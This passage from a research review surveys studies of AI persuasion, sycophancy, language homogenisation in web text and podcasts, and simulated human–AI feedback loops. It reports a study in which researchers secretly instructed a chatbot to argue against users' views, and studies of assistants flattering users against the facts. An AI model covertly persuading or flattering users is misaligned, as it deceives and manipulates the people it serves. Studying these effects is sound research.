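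The AI models moved people about 14 points toward the proposal, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters and about 5 for ordinary people. The debaters had helped choose the issues and had researched them in advance. They did slightly better after practising against the AI models, but the models were still more persuasive. The models lost their advantage only when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on the number of accurate ones.

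Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants the chance to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation seems unlikely to permanently change a population's views, though repeated ones might.

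On each issue, the persuaders argued for the same side with everyone, as in the second row of the table. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who agreed less at the start. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, so AI persuasion brought these two groups 5 points closer together than human persuasion did. The researchers point out that people who already agreed had less room to move. Even so, this suggests that strong persuasion toward one side can reduce disagreement, and it would do so whether that side was right or wrong.

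In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI responds to each participant's conspiracy belief with reasons and evidence. When this works, believers' views move closer to those of people who never believed the theory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials. Most people would welcome this loss of variety, so less variety in beliefs is not bad in itself.

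*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which models with a partisan slant shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget. People moved toward the model's side even when they belonged to the other party.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Researchers arranged all of these participants' conversations about the topic, but in everyday life people mostly ask assistants about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for several months. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot,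 and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. When they treated support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert chatbot moved the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

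The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were short, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. More mentions didn't seem to help, since people whose usual conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded.

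The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, but this was still less than a third of the open effect. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

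People exposed to the covert persuasion were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully might change more minds but would also be easier to catch.

The chatbot argued against each person's own view, as in the third row of the table, so persuading people brought supporters and opponents closer together. The open conversation moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations against UBI and opponents 0.22 toward it, narrowing the gap by 0.64. The covert chatbot narrowed it by about 0.08. A company promoting UBI would instead argue for it with everyone, which might hardly change the gap.

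The experiment suggests that a slight political slant in an ordinary assistant will have little effect on most users' policy opinions, because the relevant topics seldom come up. The effect on values could be different, because advice about a job or a family quarrel can favour independence over loyalty without anyone mentioning politics. The experiment did not test such advice.

### Assistants that agree with their users

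Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to agree with its user even when agreement isn't warranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measure it by whether models accept false claims, endorse what users did in personal conflicts, or support users' political views. If an assistant tells both Ana and Ben that they are right, it could keep their views apart or widen the gap, as in the fourth row of the table.

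*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent of those whose chatbot reinforced their view and 31 per cent of those with a balanced one. The groups were small, and only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

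In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts in experiments with 1,604 participants. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it than people whose model did not flatter them. If both sides in a quarrel used such a model, each might become surer of being right and less willing to make up. Sycophancy can therefore preserve differences of opinion while moving everyone's behaviour in the same direction.

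If most people begin with the same wrong guess, a sycophantic assistant could also keep them alike by confirming it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule. Their results suggest that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already think.

In the largest experiment on sycophancy and disagreement, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger. Others concerned investments, or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

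The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, from about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot to 0.81 with it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

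A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident about their leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent. With this version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. So sycophancy works against convergence, but the ordinary version was not sycophantic enough to cancel it. The first responses of 102 other models were about as sycophantic on average as the ordinary version, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less.

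The researchers think that people converged because the chatbot gave them useful information, and that regular users had learned to discount its flattery. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot gave more facts and a larger share of opposing considerations. But it narrowed by about as much in decisions that depended on people's own preferences as in those with a correct answer, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

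This is some of the best evidence that ordinary assistants make people more alike in something other than their writing. But Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups, not the total spread of decisions. The variance of decisions would fall by about 10 per cent if the groups were equal in size and people within each differed as much as before, but it might not fall at all if people within each group came to differ more. Most of the tasks were also unfamiliar, and people may be easier to influence on those than on opinions they have held for years. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues.

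### The spread of opinion after an ordinary conversation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest to testing directly whether ordinary assistants homogenize opinion. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the regulation of chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their proposals with the model, which had no instructions to take a side, and the rest talked to it about travel.

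About 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, but the standard deviation of their ratings rose by 0.11 points on proposals about American politics and by 0.10 on those about chatbots. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

The increase is uncertain. The comparison with people who had talked about travel gave p = 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if discussing the proposals had no effect on the spread. People may also give slightly more extreme ratings when asked a second time. The results suggest that a ten-minute conversation did not noticeably homogenize opinion and may have made it a little more varied.

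The average ratings shifted, but people's views did not homogenize. The shifts were in much the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material and discussed the same proposals in small groups. The six models also had similar effects on people's views, so using different assistants might not protect people from a shared influence.

In the deliberative polls, by contrast, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between the parties narrowed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models' sycophancy may explain the difference, since a group of citizens is more likely to contain someone who disagrees.

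Their result need not conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's. People who lean in opposite directions could move closer together on average while individuals within each group move in more varied ways. The studies also asked different types of question, and a discussion of tax policy seldom settles the matter the way advice about how much to invest can. An experiment that measured both the gap between groups and the total spread of answers on the same questions would help.

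There is little evidence about how ordinary AI use affects how much people's opinions vary, and it comes from single conversations. There is even less evidence about values. Decisions about sharing money reflect what people care about, but also what they think others will do and how well they understand the task. Nobody seems to have measured whether people's values become more alike after months of ordinary AI use.

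### How readers see AI-assisted writers

Even if people's opinions stay as varied, an assistant can change what others think those opinions are. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from either the writer's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full text. The writers could edit the new version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases.

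About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more optimistic, better educated and richer.

Röttger and colleagues measured the spread of these impressions as well as the averages. Impressions of AI-assisted writers were significantly more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics tested. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers who had seemed unsure gained about 18 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. A pull toward one point would produce this pattern, but the pattern concerns how people came across, not what they believed.

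An assistant could make people's opinions seem more extreme while making their writing more alike. If it makes supporters of a policy sound more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against, readers may think the two sides are further apart than they are, even though both now write in the same confident tone.

Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but a notice that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or choose their own paragraph more often. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position didn't work either. Generating several versions and using a program to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position cut the added extremity by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's version less often (49 per cent of the time instead of 59), partly because it also made them sound less confident and less clear.

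In a further experiment with 7,996 people, the AI-written paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further toward the writer's position than human-written ones did, on a 100-point scale. This advantage was about twice as large for the paragraphs that most distorted how the writer came across, and absent for those that distorted it least. Since the writers held many different positions, the extra persuasiveness would push readers in many directions, unless assistants also changed which positions people chose to write about.

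## Changes in published text and speech since ChatGPT

Experiments show how an assistant changes people's writing over minutes or days. Researchers study whether everyday writing has become more alike by comparing large collections of text and speech from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. These collections cover far more people than any experiment, but researchers can rarely tell from them how someone produced a particular sentence.

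A collection of text can become more uniform for several reasons. Machines may have written part of it, people may have written drafts and pasted in an assistant's edited version, or people may have changed how they write even when they aren't using an assistant. Only the last of these would mean that AI had changed people's habits as well as their documents, and only speech and unaided writing can provide direct evidence of it.

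### How much of the web AI has written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center collected about 490,000 English-language webpages archived since January 2021. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical signs of AI writing. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

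The detector flagged about 1.1 per cent of .com pages from 2021 and 2022. People must have written nearly all of those pages, so this figure is a rough estimate of how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI. In the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.4 per cent. False alarms can therefore explain only a small part of the increase, unless people have started writing in ways that the detector mistakes for AI. On .edu and .gov sites, it still flagged only about 1 per cent of pages.

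These figures measure how much AI text there is, not how varied the web is. Adding uniform text to a collection can even make the collection more varied. If AI wrote a share p of the texts, the variance of some feature of style across the whole collection is

(1 − p)H + pA + p(1 − p)D²

where H is the variance among the human texts, A is the variance among the AI texts, and D is the difference between the two averages. Suppose that H is 100, A is 60 and AI wrote 20 per cent of the texts. If the averages are equal, the total variance falls to 92. If the AI texts average 10 points higher, it rises to 108. It would fall to 60 only if AI wrote everything. Researchers who want to know about variety therefore have to measure it directly.

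### Variety in stories, news and abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured linguistic diversity in more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published their paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, in August 2026. Most of the texts come from three collections that begin in 2018: 318,490 stories that Reddit users wrote from prompts, 379,583 articles from the local news network Patch, and 80,238 computer-science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The news articles run to November 2023 and the other two collections to November 2024.

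The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the proportion of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month they calculated how much the texts varied on each measure, then averaged the five variances. They fitted a trend line that could jump when ChatGPT appeared and change slope afterwards.

They also used Binoculars, a detector that flags text whose wording is unusually predictable to a language model, to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts. They then ran a Granger causality test to check whether earlier AI use helped predict the variance better than the variance's own past did alone.

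| Collection | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards | Did AI use predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Fell | Yes |
| Patch news | Rose slightly | Dropped sharply | Fell | No |
| arXiv abstracts | Fell | No clear jump | Fell nearly three times as fast | Yes |

Variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. This is the best evidence so far that published writing has become more uniform, but it is weaker evidence that AI was the cause. The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike, and whatever was causing that might have sped up without AI. The sharp drop in Patch news is odd, because few reporters could have adopted ChatGPT the moment it appeared, and AI use did not predict variance in that collection. A change in what the site published could have caused the drop.

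A Granger test can show that one thing helps to predict another, but not that the first causes the second. The Reddit test is also fragile because it uses the previous 20 months to predict each month. This requires estimating 41 parameters from about 62 months of data, so the model can easily fit noise.

In a thesis at the University of Padua, Raccuglia compared more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found no significant homogenization in vocabulary or overall meaning. This result is compatible with the decline described above, since abstracts could become more alike in complexity without using the same words or making the same points.

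### The same text before and after editing

Sourati and colleagues isolated the effect of editing by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The twelve instructions included rephrasing the text and making it more formal. The researchers compared each text with its own rewrite, so changes in topic or author could not explain the differences.

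The researchers report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, with the largest reduction when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories. But when Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of the arXiv abstracts, their variance rose by 23 per cent, although this increase was not significant in one of the paper's two statistical tests. Some of the measures also depend on length, because longer texts repeat more words. If a model makes texts more equal in length, they will score as more uniform in complexity.

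The models mostly kept the content. In 87 per cent of cases, the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and four members of the team who rated 20 pairs for similarity of meaning gave an average of 2.97 out of 3. A rewrite can still score high on these measures despite a small change that matters, like the grammar correction that reversed a student's view of self-driving cars.

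Next the team tested whether rewriting hides an author's traits. They used essays, Facebook posts and US Congress speeches whose authors' traits were known from questionnaires or public records. They trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the programs to the rewrites. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
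|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The programs were not much better than guessing on the original text. Rewriting lowered their scores by about six points on average, which removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits and nearly all of it for age. Programs trained on rewritten text might recover some of this information.

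The programs erred in consistent directions. They more often judged authors to be older, male, less empathetic and Democratic after the text was rewritten. They often misclassified Republicans' rewritten speeches as Democrats'.

In their last study, Sourati and colleagues checked whether known links between particular words and traits survived rewriting. Some did, such as the link between neuroticism and words for negative emotions. They report that others disappeared, but several of these barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance. These lost links are weaker evidence that rewriting blurs individual differences than the loss of predictive accuracy is.

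### AI-favoured words in 34 languages

Much of the other research counts words that AI models overuse. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified them by cutting news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half. GPT-4.1-mini continued up to 100,000 of these half-sentences in each language, and Juzek compared the first 12 words of each continuation with what the journalist had written. The score for a word is

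log((m + ½) / (h + ½))

where m is the number of the model's continuations that contain the word and h is the number of human ones. Adding a half makes it possible to score words that no journalist used. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones, so the model used it over 300 times as often.

Juzek then tracked the 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5 per cent less common. Use of the AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. It rose by 89 per cent in Romanian and 26 per cent in English, but fell by 33 per cent in Persian.

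Words with similar meanings recur across the lists. Verbs with meanings such as "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns with meanings such as "importance" were in 20. But the lists partly reflect one company's models. In English, the scores for GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.85 with those for Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with those for Gemini.

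The mix of news sites in this collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that. Changes in what people write about are probably a smaller problem. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes an analysis of scientific papers in which about 190 terms surged during the pandemic, mostly nouns such as "lockdown" and "mask". The analysis also found 454 words that were far more common in 2024 than in any other year since 2010, mostly verbs and adjectives that reflect style more than subject. New research topics can't easily explain the sudden rise of words like "unparalleled".

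Earlier trends are harder to rule out. In the ten languages with records back to 2012, some AI-favoured words were already rising slowly before 2022 and then rose much faster. Juzek suggests that AI may be amplifying existing tendencies, but does not claim to show that it caused the change.

Even if AI did cause it, more frequent use of a word does not by itself show homogenization. Variety increases at first when a rare word spreads. If the share of articles containing "pivotal" rises from 1 to 10 per cent, for example, the articles differ more from one another on that feature. Juzek says the results do not imply that languages are becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

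### Unscripted speech

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied spontaneous conversation because people can't paste an assistant's words into it. They analysed 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, most of them about science and technology. For each podcast they used the same number of episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23 per cent more common on average, while their synonyms showed no significant change.

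Only five of the individual words became significantly more common, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. One of the five, "align", may have risen because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. The overall increase was much smaller than the increases in scientific writing, which suggests that most of the change in written text comes from people using AI as a tool.

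Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to podcasts from as late as April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that had at least two speakers and that a trained program classified as unscripted. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the word's own frequency over time before ChatGPT's release.

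In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. The figure was 31 per cent for business podcasts and −7 per cent for sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most strongly favours, 28 became more common in speech after the release, 13 of them clearly. The researchers repeated the test with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date and found no such rise. A slow trend that began years earlier would probably have shown up in that test.

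They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each thing pictured, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

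The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot and use them without its help, though it followed them for only a few minutes. Together with the podcasts, it is good evidence that ChatGPT has changed how some people talk. The podcasts can't show whether speakers learned the words from a chatbot, from AI-written text or from one another.

The result looks more like copying than reconstruction, since the words already existed and people repeated them intact. But a single word leaves little room for reconstruction, so people might change an assistant's explanation or argument much more when they repeat it.

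### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Yakura and colleagues found that the use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level they would have expected without ChatGPT. In the last six months of their data, use was 15 per cent below that level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in a sample from all categories. Anderson and colleagues report that the word also declined in biomedical abstracts, from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

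The use of "delve" fell below normal, which suggests that some speakers avoid it because it now sounds like AI. If people had merely stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, its use should have drifted back to normal. However, later versions of OpenAI's models remove "delve" from texts they edit. People who read those texts would encounter the word less often than before ChatGPT, which could contribute to the fall even if no one avoided it deliberately.

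The pattern is similar on the web. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that AI models use unusually often on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 a year later, and was still 26 in the first half of 2026. Yet over those last two years, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 per cent, and em dashes became twice as common. A researcher counting only a fixed list of words would therefore have missed much of the growth in AI text.

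Avoidance applies mainly to words that people recognise as signs of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have attracted less attention than "delve", and their use in podcasts has stayed high. Avoidance does not necessarily protect variety, because styles diverge if only some writers drop a word but become more alike in a new way if everyone drops the same words. Avoidance may also be unfair to people who write in a second language, who gain a lot from an assistant's help with formal English. Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to associate AI-sounding words with low skill.

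### From uniform style to uniform belief

None of these studies asked people what they believe. People with opposed views often share a style, as opposing lawyers do when they write in the same formal register. Similarly, rewriting the congressional speeches made Republicans sound more like Democrats to a computer program, but it could not have changed the beliefs of the speakers, who had given the speeches years earlier.

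In their review of homogenization, Sourati and colleagues argue that uniform style could lead to uniform thought. They say LLMs favour common viewpoints and ways of reasoning as well as common phrases, and that people use the models to develop ideas, not just to polish finished ones. The ideas that occur to someone depend partly on cues in their surroundings, and an assistant gives millions of people nearly the same cues. The resulting text enters public discussion and the training data of later models, which strengthens the same patterns.

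They also argue that AI models could change how people reason. Developers and users often have models work through problems in explicit steps, a method called chain-of-thought. If people come to regard this as the proper way to reason, they may rely less on intuition or loose association, which sometimes solve problems that step-by-step reasoning doesn't.

People who never use AI could be affected too. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports Sourati's view that people will feel pressure to speak and think as many others around them do to seem credible.

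Some steps in this argument have experimental support. Suggestions from one model can make people's ideas more alike, and a biased assistant can shift opinions even among people who accept none of its wording. But the assistant supplied content in those cases, so they don't show that a shared style alone would make people think alike. The paper on linguistic diversity goes further, quoting George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to warn that less varied language could narrow the range of thought. In the novel, the government abolishes words so that people cannot express certain ideas, whereas AI assistants make some words more common and leave the others available.

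## Simulations of people and AI models learning from each other

Developers train AI models on text that people wrote, people learn from the models' answers, and developers then train later models on what those people write. Chains in which a model repeatedly rewrites text leave out the retraining, so the model never changes. Nobody can yet observe this loop over decades, and researchers have mostly studied it with equations and simulated populations.

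In the simple model given by the pull equation, retraining an assistant changes where people's views end up but not how quickly they become more alike. Suppose that people's views on some issue average 60 on a 100-point scale, and an assistant moves everyone 30 per cent of the way toward 50. The average falls to 57. If the assistant never changes, the average keeps falling toward 50. If developers retrain it to match its users' new average, it pulls everyone toward 57 and the average stays there. The differences between people shrink equally fast in both cases.

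### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) is about a worse outcome, in which a population becomes confident of something false and can't correct the error. In its formal model, a group of people and one AI all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new, imprecise measurement in every round, so anyone working alone would eventually get it right. But people also read the AI's current estimate, and the AI reads everyone's. Each gives the other's estimate more weight when the other is more confident and more trusted.

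The trouble is that both sides treat the other as an independent source. Someone who tells the AI that the number is 12 may later hear from the AI that it is close to 12. They take this as support, although part of it is their own opinion coming back. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and so on. Whether this gets out of hand depends on the quantity

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. For each unit of confidence that the AI passes on, this is how much comes back to it. Above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence builds up only steadily, so accidents in the first few measurements decide the result. When Qiu and colleagues set the quantity to 0.9, their simulated groups approached the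 right answer. At 1.1, every group settled on a wrong one.

With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. The threshold is this low only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence, as if each user's beliefs were independent evidence. If it divided its trust among them, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), lock-in would require λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

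The result therefore depends on double counting, which people could reduce by remembering where an AI's opinions come from. In the report's terms, the process is reconstruction, because everyone blends what they hear into a new estimate rather than choosing among existing ones. But it has no fixed attractor, because the end point depends on chance. The model is also more about error than variety, since people come to agree below the threshold too, where they settle on the truth.

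Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add conversation between people. Everyone starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages the views of their contacts with the output of an AI trained on the population's beliefs. The AI updates by the rule

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × current beliefs

so a low ρ means fast retraining. People talk mostly to members of their own group, which gives a majority too much influence even without AI. For example, if a majority makes up two-thirds of the population and people are five times as likely to have a contact inside their group as outside it, the majority's evidence gets 76 per cent of the weight in the final consensus. A fast-updating AI learns this distortion and feeds it back. Below some value of ρ, practically no way of weighting the training data reliably improves on having no AI across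 the range of societies the economists considered. Slower updating leaves some that do.

In this model too, blending produces the agreement, so everyone ends up with the same belief whether or not there is an AI. The model can therefore show that an assistant makes the consensus less accurate or gives one group more influence over it, but not that an assistant causes the consensus.

### A hundred simulated Reddit users

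Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people whose opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

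On all four topics, the opinions became much more alike and gathered near one end of the scale instead of the middle. Opinions about whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring started in two groups, with an overall average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9.

Averaging can't produce this result, because an average always lies within the range of the views that went into it, and a group that only averaged would have stayed near 0.5. The models must have changed the opinions as they summarised and revised them, which is convergent transformation. This transformation may have little to do with how people behave, because the same model played everyone. Any tendency it has would affect the authority and all 100 followers alike, and in Ko and Geiping's debates GPT-4.1 Nano shifted easily toward its partners. The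 followers were also told to defer and got no new evidence about the topic. The simulation shows that this kind of loop can narrow opinion when the people in it behave like GPT-4.1 Nano.

### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site offering free access to OpenAI's models. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters nearer the root. Their main analysis covers the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

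To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. The score is

D = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and C is the number in that smallest cluster. If the tree held a million concepts and every pair shared a cluster of 1,000, D would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Unrelated concepts give a score of 1 and identical ones a score of 0.

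Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked for a sudden change in the slope of the trend on the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. Three such days had enough data, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4, and the trend turned downward at all three. The result for the second GPT-3.5 switch was fragile, since only some of the alternative measures of diversity showed the same result.

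A kink is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences on what people write change smoothly. But a new version might attract different users or suit different tasks. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were, their language and the date. All six variants of this analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). Repeating the kink test on arbitrary dates, as Yakura and colleagues did with podcasts, would show how often kinks appear without an update.

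Even if the updates did cause the decline, that wouldn't show that the loop did, because the loop requires each new version to have learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. OpenAI's pages for *GPT-3.5 Turbo* and *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613*, a version from June 2023, both list a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. That cutoff is more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so the main training text for these models can't have contained much that ChatGPT had influenced. The loop could still have worked through more recent conversations or ratings, which OpenAI may have used in the later stages of training, and the objection doesn't cover the GPT-4 update. But a simpler explanation would fit just as well. If a new version were better at one popular task, or more reluctant to discuss some subjects, its users' messages would become less varied without any feedback.

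The measure also tracks the topics people raise rather than their opinions on them. It counts two users as similar if they argue opposite sides of abortion, and as different if one asks about abortion and the other about fasting. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies could find out by running randomized experiments with their own users. For now, the data support the claim that the range of value-related topics narrowed after some updates, but they offer little evidence that people and models were reinforcing each other's beliefs.

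### When central views are cheap

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) looks at effort instead of trust. Someone who wants to understand a subject can read a whole book or a two-paragraph AI summary. The summary takes less effort but covers only the main points. If enough people choose it, rare ideas may drop out of public knowledge.

In Peterson's simulation, a bell curve represents everything there is to know, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can draw an idea from the whole curve at full price, draw one from the middle at a discount, or do nothing. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge. People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them. People gradually learn this from earlier payoffs.

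Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two curves are identical, to 1, where they don't overlap. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 when AI was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half price. The discount widened the gap less when people learned faster from past payoffs, because they noticed sooner that rare ideas had become worth paying for.

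These figures assume a very narrow AI, which offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. On a normal curve, that leaves out about 45 per cent of ideas. When Peterson widened the range to two standard deviations, which leaves out about 5 per cent, the effect was minimal. The figures also depend on the assumption that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know. The AI's range then narrows to match. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stops changing.

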